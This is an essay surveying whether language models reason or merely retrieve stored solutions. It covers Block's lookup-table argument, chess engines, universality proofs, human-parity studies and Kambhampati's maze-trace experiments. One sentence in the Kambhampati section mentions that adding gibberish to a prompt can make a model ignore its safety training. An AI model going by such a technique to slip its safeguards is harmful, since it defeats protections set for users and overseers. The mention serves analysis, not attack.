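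The result hardly depends on the physics. If Shieber's figure were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the machine would last for about 800 words, which is still under five minutes. Other estimates of the universe's capacity are much lower, between $10^{90}$ and $10^{120}$ bits. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (2014), he shortened the time further by allowing for how long communication takes.

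Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, which would let the whole store fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely its matter divides.

The weaker part of Shieber's argument is its assumption that the examiner draws tests evenly from everything that could be said. No examiner does this. People mostly ask common questions, which are a tiny and repetitive part of what they could ask, so a store that covered those questions might do very well. This matters a good deal for language models, because much of what people ask them resembles something in their training data. The argument is strongest where someone can draw the questions at random, as with Levesque's sheets of numbers.

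Shieber claims only that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, and leaves open the possibility that another objection succeeds.

### Finite tasks and finite machines

An obvious objection is that a large enough table can do any task with an upper limit on its size, because such a task has a finite number of possible questions. Every physical computer is also finite. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display, for example, can answer only so many questions, and a table could give the same answers. It therefore seems wrong to say that a procedure can do something a table can't, since no real procedure goes on forever.

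The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the first half of this objection himself in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He supposes that two people never exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of every conversation up to that length is finite, so a computer could in principle answer from it. He concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to computers passing the Turing test, it can't be found in computability theory, which ignores how much time and memory a program uses. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass the test has to claim that passing would take too much time, memory or some other resource.

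So the view that mechanism matters has to rest on resources. Aaronson's field, computational complexity theory, studies how the resources a problem needs grow with its size. For $k$ numbers of $n$ digits each, the two books need

$$\text{Book A: } 10^{kn} \text{ entries} \qquad\qquad \text{Book B: about } 3kn \text{ look-ups}$$

The first kind of growth is exponential, because the size of the question appears in the exponent. The second is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Aaronson compares the difference to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He thinks this distinction is more useful than the one between finite and infinite, which leaves out most of what people care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one.

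The labels "polynomial" and "exponential" can mislead, though. Aaronson points out that a method that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential and one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one would be much faster in practice. A table is also often sensible for small tasks. The 81 million products of four-digit numbers would take up a few hundred megabytes, which would fit on a phone. The argument applies only when the table is too large to store, so one has to calculate the table's size for each task.

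What matters about the finite calculator is what someone would have to add for it to answer longer questions. Like the multiplier, it needs more room for digits but no new facts about numbers. Levesque makes a similar point about Book B, which covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He thinks people say, as a courtesy, that a person with this book knows how to add, because they can see that a page or so of changes would make it work for any list.

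Block discusses much the same difference. He notes that people are finite too, and that nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. He grants that people, unlike his machine, would have an unlimited capacity for conversation if we ignored death, boredom and limited memory. But he argues that specifying which limits to ignore requires saying what the parts of the mind are and what each does. He makes the same complaint about an amendment urged by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which would define intelligence as giving sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search. Block says this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the processing.

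He seems to be right about that, and the people who answer him mostly accept it. They disagree with him about why the processing matters. Block thinks two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and one of them still wouldn't be intelligent. Levesque and Shieber think no such pair could exist once the situations are varied enough, because the system with the wrong mechanism would run out of space and start to fail. Their version is more useful for anyone studying language models, since it leads to predictions about failures and doesn't depend on how one uses the word "intelligent".

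Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is of this kind. Asking whether somebody knows Spanish or the rules of bridge is like asking whether they have a method for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. This explains how a person can know that 43 × 37 = 1,591, perhaps by working out 40² − 3², but be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591. The two questions have the same content, but there is a fast method for multiplying and no known fast method for finding factors.

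Aaronson is more hesitant about minds. Some of Searle's critics have argued that a compact, efficient program that passed the Turing test would have to contain concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain how it passed with so little code and computation. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting because it would mean that whether a program has a mind depends on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth, but he declines to take a position on it.

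### Chess by table, search and network

Addition is an easy case because a fast procedure always gives the right answer, but no one knows of such a procedure for chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that when chess is extended to larger boards, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. So every chess program involves a compromise, and the best-known kinds involve different ones.

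An endgame tablebase is a real-life Book A. It holds every position with only a few pieces left, together with the result if both sides play perfectly. Programs build it by working backwards from the checkmates. They mark the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then the positions from which the opponent can't avoid those, and so on until there is nothing left to mark. A player can then play perfectly by looking up each position.

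In the widely used Syzygy format, the tables for up to five pieces, including the kings, take about 1 gigabyte. The six-piece tables take about 150 gigabytes, and the seven-piece tables, which date from 2018, take about 18 terabytes. Each extra piece multiplied the size by more than a hundred. At that rate the eight-piece tables would need around 2,000 terabytes, and a game starts with thirty-two pieces. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that there are about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal chess positions. That is fewer than the atoms in the Earth, so a complete table would fit in the universe, unlike Levesque's Book A, but it is far beyond anything people could build.

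Engines such as Stockfish search instead. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works back to find the move that leads to the best position it can force. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means about 1.5 million lines of play, and looking five ahead means more than 50 million. Skipping lines that can't change the decision reduces the multiplier from 35 to about 6 at best, so the number of lines still grows exponentially. But the engine plays better with more time and only somewhat worse with less, whereas the tablebase contains no information about positions outside it.

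*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a third kind of player, a transformer with 270 million parameters that looks at no future positions while it plays. The researchers took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second rating each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion ratings and would have taken one processor about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict the ratings from the position and the move. To play, a program uses it to rate each legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating.

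It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, though ratings on that site tend to be higher than official ones. Against other programs it reached only 2299. When it is winning easily, it may rate several moves at about 99% likely to win, with nothing to single out the one that finishes the game, so it can switch between them without making progress. Its input is also only the current position, without the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. The researchers dealt with the first problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when several looked almost certain to win.

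This player is a network that gives quick and usually good estimates. Stockfish did most of the searching beforehand, when it rated the moves, and training compressed the results into the network. The network doesn't search during play, at least not in a way that anybody programmed. It also isn't a table of positions, because ten million games contain at most a billion positions, a negligible part of the $5 \times 10^{44}$ possible, and after the opening moves a game usually reaches a position that no earlier game has.

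Block tells a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. His play echoes their intelligence and is no evidence of his own. The transformer's skill is also an echo in one sense, because it learned from Stockfish's ratings. But the transformer chooses good moves in positions that Stockfish never rated for it, while Jones would be helpless without the grandmasters.

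Adapting the three players to a new rule takes quite different amounts of work. If knights moved three squares in one direction and one to the side, the tablebase's owner would have to recompute every table with a knight, and every table with a pawn, since a pawn can become a knight. Stockfish's programmers would change a few lines of code and the search would work at once, though its estimates would still reflect the old knight until they adjusted those too. The transformer would still play legal moves, because another program supplies them, but it would rate them by the old rules until someone trained it on many new ratings.

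### Systems that store parts and combine them

Levesque describes two more books that are closer to how most real systems work. Book D is like Book B, except that its table holds the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, so it has ten thousand entries and handles two columns at a time. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, $10^{20}$ sums in all. The person looks up the sum of the first two numbers, then adds the third to the result in the same way, and keeps track of the carried digits on paper.

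Levesque counts using either Book C or Book D as addition. Book D is addition with a hundred digits instead of ten, and Book C is addition with ten billion. He thinks the size of the stored table makes no difference, as long as the system also has a procedure for combining entries that carries over to longer lists. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person with Book C would look up the answer in one step, and Levesque wouldn't say that this person knew how to add. So the same table can be used either just to look up answers or as part of a method of addition.

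Even the endgame tablebases aren't quite pure storage. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions in 18 terabytes, well under one bit per position. This is possible only because neighbouring positions tend to have the same result, so one compressed description can cover many of them. A program reading the tables also has to try captures in some positions, because the files leave out results that it can work out that way.

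The argument from size therefore rules out only a system with a separate stored answer for every question. A language model with a trillion weights can't be such a system if it reliably adds Levesque's sheets of numbers without outside help. But most people who describe language models as synthesising known solutions mean a system that stores many solutions in compressed form and combines parts of them, rather than anything like Block's machine. The exponential growth that makes a table too large to store helps such a system. If it has a million partial solutions and can use any ten of them in sequence, it can produce $10^{60}$ combinations.

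Modest use of computing resources also doesn't show what kind of process is at work. Block describes a computer that predicts what a philosopher will say by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. It would need no exponential search and could run for a decade on the same equipment as for an hour, but he suggests that it would be calculating particle paths and not doing philosophy. Shieber reports that Block later thought this claim went too far. It is also much easier to show that one method needs too many resources than to show that every efficient method must work in a particular way. Aaronson stresses how little anyone can prove about what all efficient methods must do, and mathematicians still can't prove that finding solutions to puzzles like Sudoku is harder in general than checking them.

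A system that combines stored parts has to pick the right combination out of $10^{60}$ and carry it through without losing track. How far a transformer can carry it through depends partly on its fixed number of layers. To show that such a system isn't reasoning, someone would have to find a fault in how it chooses and combines the parts, because a person using Book B stores parts too.

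## The view that combining known solutions is a way of reasoning

Levesque counts a person following Book B as adding, even though every step is a look-up. Some people similarly accept that a language model combines solutions from its training data, but don't think this is a reason to deny that it reasons. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "combining" means, because people use the word for at least four procedures, some much weaker than others.

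### Picking, averaging, adapting and composing

Suppose someone asks a machine what day of the week 4 July 2030 is. The machine has stored some dates with their weekdays, and the closest are Monday 1 July 2030 and Tuesday 9 July 2030.

It could pick the nearest date and copy the answer, but that gives Monday, which is wrong. Picking works well when a small change in the question rarely changes the answer, as in recognising a cat from a similar photograph. It fails here because moving the date by one day always changes the weekday.

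It could average the two answers. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the stored answers are 1 and 2, and any average of them lies between 1 and 2. The right answer is 4. Averaging suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as the temperature between two weather stations. (Domingos's weighted sum doesn't have this limit, because its weights needn't add up to one.)

The machine could also adapt a stored answer. It starts from Monday 1 July, counts forward three days and correctly gets Thursday. To do this, it needs a rule for how the number of days between two dates changes the weekday, and the store doesn't contain one. Adapting gets harder as the nearest stored date gets further away. If the question is about 4 July 2130 and the store ends in 2030, a machine that can only count forward a few days can't answer it.

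The machine can find the weekday for 2130 by composing one-year steps. Moving one year ahead shifts the weekday by one, or by two if a 29 February falls in between. The machine starts from Thursday in 2030 and gets Friday for 2031, Sunday for 2032 and, after a hundred steps, Tuesday for 2130. Each step starts from the previous result, so the machine only has to keep track of the current year and weekday. Apart from working out which years are leap years, every step is a look-up in a table with fourteen rows, one for each weekday with and without a leap day.

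Reaching the year 3030 would take another 900 steps but no new rows. A mistake can still stop the machine. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 steps right only 37% of the time.

The claim that a model "only combines known solutions" is a serious criticism if "combines" means picking or averaging, because the model would then fail on most problems that need an exact answer. It is hardly a criticism if "combines" means composing, which is what the multiplier does. Bottou's definition of reasoning as the algebraic manipulation of acquired knowledge fits composing, and perhaps adapting, but does not fit picking well.

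### How far composition can go

Every Boolean function, meaning one that takes a fixed number of zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one, can be built from a single simple part of computer chips, the NAND gate. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. Feeding the same signal into both inputs inverts it, which gives NOT. Inverting a NAND gate's output gives AND, and inverting both its inputs gives OR. For each combination of inputs that should give 1, an engineer can use these gates to build a circuit that detects exactly that combination, then join all the detectors with OR.

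The circuit in this proof is a lookup table, with one detector for each row whose output is 1. Some functions have much smaller circuits. Nine NAND gates can add one column of two binary numbers, including the carry, so an adder's gate count grows only linearly with the length of the numbers. But Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly all Boolean functions need a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. NAND's universality guarantees that the right combination of gates exists, but it may be too large to build, and we may not know how to find it.

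A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, while a procedure like long multiplication works for numbers of any length. The theory of recursive functions, which mathematicians developed in the 1930s, covers such procedures. It starts with the number zero, the operation of adding one, and the operation of picking one item from a list of inputs. It has three ways to build new functions from these.

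Composition feeds the output of one function into another. Recursion defines a function's value for each number from its value for the number before. Addition and multiplication, for example, are

$$x + 0 = x, \qquad x + (y+1) = (x+y) + 1$$

$$x \cdot 0 = 0, \qquad x \cdot (y+1) = x \cdot y + x$$

Working out 4,827 × 3,516 like this means adding one 16,971,732 times, but it gives the right product. The last method, minimisation, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until one passes a given test. For example, it could find the smallest number above 1 that divides 1,591, which is 37. If no number passes the test, the search never ends.

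These methods produce exactly the functions that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nobody can prove but nearly everyone in the field accepts, no step-by-step procedure can compute anything more. So some combination of these few parts can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can.

This depends on repetition, though, because the number of steps must be able to grow with the problem. Combining the starting functions a fixed number of times, without recursion or minimisation, can do no more than add a constant to one of the inputs.

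### Retrieval as an instruction set

A Turing machine works by looking up each step in a table. It has a tape divided into cells, each with a symbol on it, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if the right symbols are on the tape.

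Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had a language model do the look-ups. He used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The universal machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. He wrote a prompt for each state, and a small outside program stores the tape. At each step, the program inserts the current symbol into the current state's prompt and sends it to the model. In state A with a 0 on the tape, for instance, the model should reply with a line that means "write 0, move right, go to state B". The program follows the instruction and sends the next prompt, until it receives an instruction to halt.

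Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29, and every reply was correct. He had set the model to always choose its most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. Checking the 29 cases was therefore enough to prove that the whole system could run any program.

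Schuurmans limited the outside program to simple operations, such as finding a pattern in a line of text or adding one to the head's position, which don't amount to a universal computer by themselves. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), still treats the outside program as a weakness and removes it by using the model's growing text as the memory. Its universal system consists of rules that read the first symbols of a string and add new ones to the end. On the website Synced, He (2024) reports that the system has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

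Schuurmans's proof would still hold if a 29-line lookup table replaced Flan-U-PaLM's 540 billion parameters. The proof supports the view that retrieval can be the basic operation of a system that reasons, because retrieval in a loop with a memory is enough for any computation. But it is very weak evidence about how Flan-U-PaLM answers ordinary questions.

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) puts the table inside the transformer itself. Its proof represents a Turing machine's table as a matrix with a row for each combination of state and symbol. Each row has a single 1, whose position encodes what to do next, and multiplying by the matrix picks out the row for the current state and symbol. For a machine of the size Schuurmans used, this matrix would have 30 rows and 60 columns.

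Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a more general account. An ordinary computer finds an item in memory by its address, while an associative memory finds the item most similar to a query. An earlier memo from the laboratory, *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, describes deep networks as approximate lookup tables that aren't powerful enough for language or logic by themselves, but become powerful with recurrence, which feeds results back in, and hidden states, which carry information from step to step. *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) describes an "Associative Turing Machine" that repeatedly reads from its memory using a query based on its current state, then updates the state with what it has read.

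In a transformer, they say, attention does the reading. Attention is the part of each layer that draws on information from other positions in the text. Each position $i$ has a key $k_i$, which other positions can match against, and a value $v_i$, which is the information it supplies. For a query $q$, the result is

$$\text{read}(q) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

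A transformer's attention weights add up to one, so every read is a weighted average. If one key matches the query much better than the others, its weight is close to one and the read effectively picks the nearest item. The rest of the layer updates the state, and the next layer reads again. So a transformer can compose by repeating reads that each only pick or average.

### What the proofs assume

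An average that nearly picks out one item isn't quite the same as exact retrieval. Suppose the best match scores 10 points higher than every other item. Among a thousand items it gets about 96% of the weight, but among a million it gets only about 2%, and the result is mostly noise. The 2019 proof avoids this problem by assumption. It requires attention to go entirely to the best match, or to be split equally among tied best matches, as Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transformers and Turing Machines*. It also requires information about each item's position, and intermediate steps. Schuurmans adds that proofs which build a machine into a network's weights typically need numbers of unlimited or very high precision.

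His own proof gets exactness from how the model chooses tokens. When a model always writes its most likely token, an error inside the network disappears unless it is big enough to change which token the model writes. A person copying a text does something similar when they read a badly written 7 as a 7 and write it out clearly.

All the proofs assume unlimited memory. A model that can take in only a limited amount of text, such as the 4,096 tokens in Schuurmans's example, has a finite number of states unless it can write to external memory. Poggio and Buchet's claim also holds only "given enough time and memory". In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) calls the transformer a "Read-Only" version of their machine. The book is a draft written with the help of language models, and Poggio warns that it contains errors. The memory assumption is probably the least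 troubling, since every physical computer has limited memory.

A more serious objection is that these proofs show what a network could do with suitable weights or prompts, while people who ask whether a model reasons want to know what training has produced. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions a 1995 proof that recurrent networks can simulate any procedure, but only "*if* properly wired". The paper showed that a network with added memory could learn to copy and sort from examples, which was still a new result nineteen years after that proof.

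Universality is also too common to be a sign of reasoning. Schuurmans first considered simulating Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is universal if it starts from an endless repeating pattern. Hardly anyone would say that a row of cells reasons. Schuurmans proved that Flan-U-PaLM could run any program if given a memory, but he couldn't get it to reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B". He had to rewrite them all without the "otherwise", and some other models failed even then. He expected better models to have less trouble, which seems likely.

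Poggio and Buchet reply, in effect, that gradient descent connects the parts. They call it the programmer and say that training compiles an algorithm into the network. That may happen in some cases, but their theorem doesn't show it. Bai and colleagues' work on small transformers gives reason for doubt. Weights that multiply correctly existed, and one training method found them, but training on questions and answers alone never did.

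### Solved cases in human problem solving

The view has older support from work on how people solve problems in practice. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advises a student who is stuck to look for a related problem that somebody has already solved. His main example is finding the diagonal of a rectangular box. The student already knows how to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. If the student draws the diagonal of the base, the box contains two such triangles. In a 3 by 4 by 12 box, the diagonal of the base is 5, and the triangle with shorter sides 5 and 12 gives the answer, 13. The student has used one known solution twice, and the hard part was seeing where to draw the extra line.

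In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, argued that people understand new events by being reminded of old ones. In one of his examples, a man complains that his wife won't cook his steak as rare as he likes it. This reminds his friend of a barber in England who, decades earlier, wouldn't cut the friend's hair as short as he wanted. The stories differ on the surface, but in both, someone who could easily do as asked finds the request too extreme.

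Schank, his student Janet Kolodner and others turned this into a method of building programs, called case-based reasoning. A program retrieves a solved case, adapts it, tests the result and stores it for later. Kristian Hammond's program CHEF, from 1986, planned recipes this way. When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, it adapted one with beef and green beans. Its simulation of the recipe predicted that the broccoli would be soggy, because beef gives off liquid as it cooks. CHEF traced the problem to its cause, changed the plan to cook the two separately, and stored the lesson. The researchers readily called this reasoning, but CHEF had rules about causes as well as a store of recipes.

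In the 1980s, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University described two ways for a program to reuse old solutions, a distinction that is useful for thinking about language models. In the first, the program edits an old solution until it fits the new problem. In the second, derivational analogy, it stores how it reached the old solution, including the reasons for each choice and the alternatives it rejected. On a new problem, it goes through those choices again and keeps each one only if the reason for it still holds. His example was a programmer who has written a sorting program in Pascal and must now write it in LISP. The programmer can reuse most of the design decisions but little of the code.

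A language model's training data contains many derivations as well as answers, so a model could in principle reuse either. But only a system that rechecks its reasons is likely to notice when a change to a familiar problem makes an old step pointless. Case-based reasoning therefore gives some support to the view that reuse can be reasoning, but it also suggests that reuse counts as reasoning only if the system can tell when an old solution doesn't apply.

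### The argument from human parity

People often fail to meet this condition themselves. According to the argument from human parity, if a certain kind of mistake shows that language models don't reason, it should show the same about people who make it.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* with 433 short questions about everyday events. One reads "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around" and asks whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would get half of them right. The study gave 55 questions each to 142 people and also tested 46 language models.

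People got 71% right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%. Details that shouldn't matter affected people's answers. They did slightly better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%). The effect was larger in questions where food or drink is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People correctly answered that it would get colder 79% of the time when it was coffee, but less than 1% of the time when it was stew.

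The models tended to do badly on the same questions as people. Of the 46 models, gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model that scored 61%, matched people most closely. Across the 22 types of question, the correlation between its results and people's was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate, but it held across models. Carelessness doesn't explain the people's errors, since members of a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again and wrote justifications for them.

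The researchers then looked inside the models at attention heads, the separate units in each layer that take in information from other parts of the text. They ran a model on one question and replaced a single head's output with its output for a slightly different question. Some of the differences matter, such as changing "North" to "South", and others don't, such as changing "painting" to "mountain". This let the researchers separate heads that respond mainly to the abstract relation from heads that respond mainly to the content. As they switched off content heads, gemma-4-12b's answers soon became less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The result was similar when they combined the data from 15 models.

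Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching leads these models to answer as people do. They think people also match patterns, and that doing so is sensible because the details usually matter in everyday life. They add that if sensitivity to content meant a system wasn't reasoning, then people wouldn't really reason either, which they consider dubious.

The evidence about the models is better than the evidence about people, because the researchers could switch off parts of a model but not parts of a person's brain. Models that learn from human writing could also make the same errors as people through a different process. Some of the errors may not be failures of reasoning, since the researchers acknowledge that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. A person who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because there is little other reason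 to mention the stove. The researchers also couldn't look inside the most accurate models, whose answers were less like people's, so the study can't show whether those models work by matching patterns too.

Even if people do match patterns, the argument shows only that mistakes of this kind can't prove that a system never reasons. People make these mistakes and can also, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, step back and see that they were wrong. The argument doesn't show that a person who said the stew would get warmer was reasoning at the time, so someone could reasonably say that people often answer without reasoning and that models do too.

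Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying people who are good at it, and adults use many shortcuts whose principles they never understood. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so Kempt and Lavie find it odd to demand flawless reasoning from a model. They also reject comparing language models to parrots, because a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, can use what it has just written to correct itself.

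Kempt and Lavie answer an objection from the management researchers Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that a system trained only on data has no causal expectations about the world, can't strictly deduce anything, and will confuse cases that look alike but have different causes. Kempt and Lavie accept much of this and agree that it helps explain why models are brittle, but they think Felin and Holweg underestimate what models can do by correcting themselves. The stew question slightly supports Kempt and Lavie, since most people seem to have made the mistake that Felin and Holweg expect machines to make.

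Kempt and Lavie's case is weaker where it assumes that the written steps help produce the answer. They report an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a written chain of thought, on a task the model couldn't do without one or the other. In that experiment, the extra tokens seem to have let the network do more computation, and their content made no difference. A model that solves a problem this way may still be reasoning, but not by imitating the steps a person would write down.

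## The view that language models retrieve approximately and do not reason

Subbarao Kambhampati draws a stronger conclusion from results like the one with filler tokens. If a model doesn't need its written steps to be meaningful, he sees little reason to believe that it reaches its answers by following them, and he has proposed another explanation for how it produces those answers.

### Kambhampati's hypothesis

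Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model given a new problem produces text that looks like a solution by combining pieces that resemble worked solutions in its training data, but it does not carry out the procedure those solutions describe.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a chain of thought helps. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter as long as they help you remember something useful. The extra text changes which continuation is most likely, so a good chain of thought is one that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not a reader can understand it. He also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because the way developers train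 these models makes that harder than guessing the solution.

His group gives a more exact version, which it calls speculative, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* For a problem $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T \text{ alone})$$

Training would then teach the model to find a helpful $A$ for each problem. $A$ need not be readable, and the group points out that adding gibberish to a prompt can get a model to ignore its safety training. But the inequality also holds when $A$ is a correct partial solution. The first few digits of a long multiplication, for example, make the right product more likely, so the formula fits written reasoning as well as meaningless text.

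### How checking could make retrieval succeed

Kambhampati argues that a system can guess and still do well if something else rejects the wrong guesses. This would explain how reasoning models could get their current results through approximate retrieval, which sounds too weak to produce them.

Suppose a model's attempts at a certain problem are right 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. In a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. A perfect checker will find it, so the model and checker together nearly always succeed, even though the model itself has not improved. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses such a checker, a program called Lean that verifies formal proofs. If the checker also reports what was wrong, the model can use the report in its next attempt.

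Outside checkers can't explain every success. Sébastien Bubeck insists that OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof by its own chain of thought, and that people don't use the proof checker Lean when they reason. Kambhampati's group explains the success of models working alone by reinforcement learning in which software marks the answers, which it describes as compiling the checker's signal into the model. Such training would account for the especially steady progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers.

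The group also cites a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence consists of moving the test part of "generate and test" into the generator. This is an odd choice for a sceptic, because if training does this, the finished model has acquired some way of avoiding wrong answers by itself, which is a good part of what people mean by reasoning.

A checker can only select from what the model produces. If a correct proof turns up once in a trillion attempts, the checker is no practical help, either in training or afterwards. So a model that reliably solves long problems must produce good attempts fairly often, and the checker doesn't explain how it does that.

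### Training on correct and irrelevant traces

Nobody can verify every step in the pages of English that a commercial model writes, so Kambhampati's laboratory chose a task whose steps a program could check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid.

They took their worked solutions from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each cell $n$ a score

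$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell and $h(n)$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. It explores the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The researchers had it print a line whenever it listed or explored a cell. These lines form a trace, which another program can check operation by operation.

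Each transformer had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. Some learned from correct traces. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct path through the maze given. They then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of each type.

| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, mazes with loops |
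|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported |
| Trace for the same maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Trace for a different maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, yet they were more accurate than the models trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised the shuffled-trace model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, still without a single valid trace. It also raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among that model's correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. When the researchers mixed correct and shuffled traces in the training data, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. They suggest that the consistency of the trace format helps the models, rather than its correctness.

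The models that learned from correct traces did better at A* than the paper's conclusions suggest. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a fully valid trace, and a single wrong operation makes a trace invalid. A separate model, trained on 50,000 mazes, was also tested on mazes that needed longer traces than any it had seen, up to 4,500 tokens. On the mazes that needed the longest traces, 51.8% of its correct answers had valid traces. An operation takes about five tokens, so these traces contain 800 or more operations. If half of them contain no error, fewer than one operation in a thousand is wrong, at least when the answer is right. Valmeekam and colleagues' conclusion that this model learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism seems too strong.

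The model's accuracy at different trace lengths supports this view better. The model was trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and found a correct path for 67.8% of new mazes in that range. If it ran A* with a small, constant chance of error at each operation, it should solve about 90% of mazes with shorter traces and about 50% of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,500 tokens. It solved 72.8% of the shorter ones, 35.0% of those from 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those from 4,000 to 4,500. Because it did worse than expected on easier mazes as well as harder ones, its success seems to depend on how much a maze resembles its training data. In a further test, the start and goal lay in open space with no walls between them. This is trivial for A*, but a model trained on complex mazes solved only 5 of 100, and often kept generating tokens until it reached its length limit.

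The shuffled traces are the best evidence that the meaning of the written steps can be irrelevant, but they are much weaker evidence for retrieval. There are more than $10^{100}$ mazes of the type without loops, and changing one wall can completely change the only route, so copying the path from the most similar maze would rarely work. A model that solves 99.5% of new mazes must be working out the route somehow. Its written trace is about some other maze, so it must be doing this in its layers, through computation that the text doesn't show, perhaps using the extra tokens only as room to work.

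That computation isn't A* or anything as general. The model trained on shuffled traces for mazes without loops solved only 0.2% of the mazes with loops that the researchers used to train their other models. This failure doesn't rule out a more limited method. For example, a person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the goal in a maze without loops, but may circle forever in a maze that has them. Nobody has shown what the network computes instead of A*.

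These models are small and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they retrained Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and Kambhampati's group reports similar findings for question answering. These results don't show how often a large commercial model writes steps unrelated to its answer.

### Which written steps affect the answer

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of individual steps in models that people actually use. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, let a model write its chain of thought, then changed some of the numbers in it and asked for an answer straight away.

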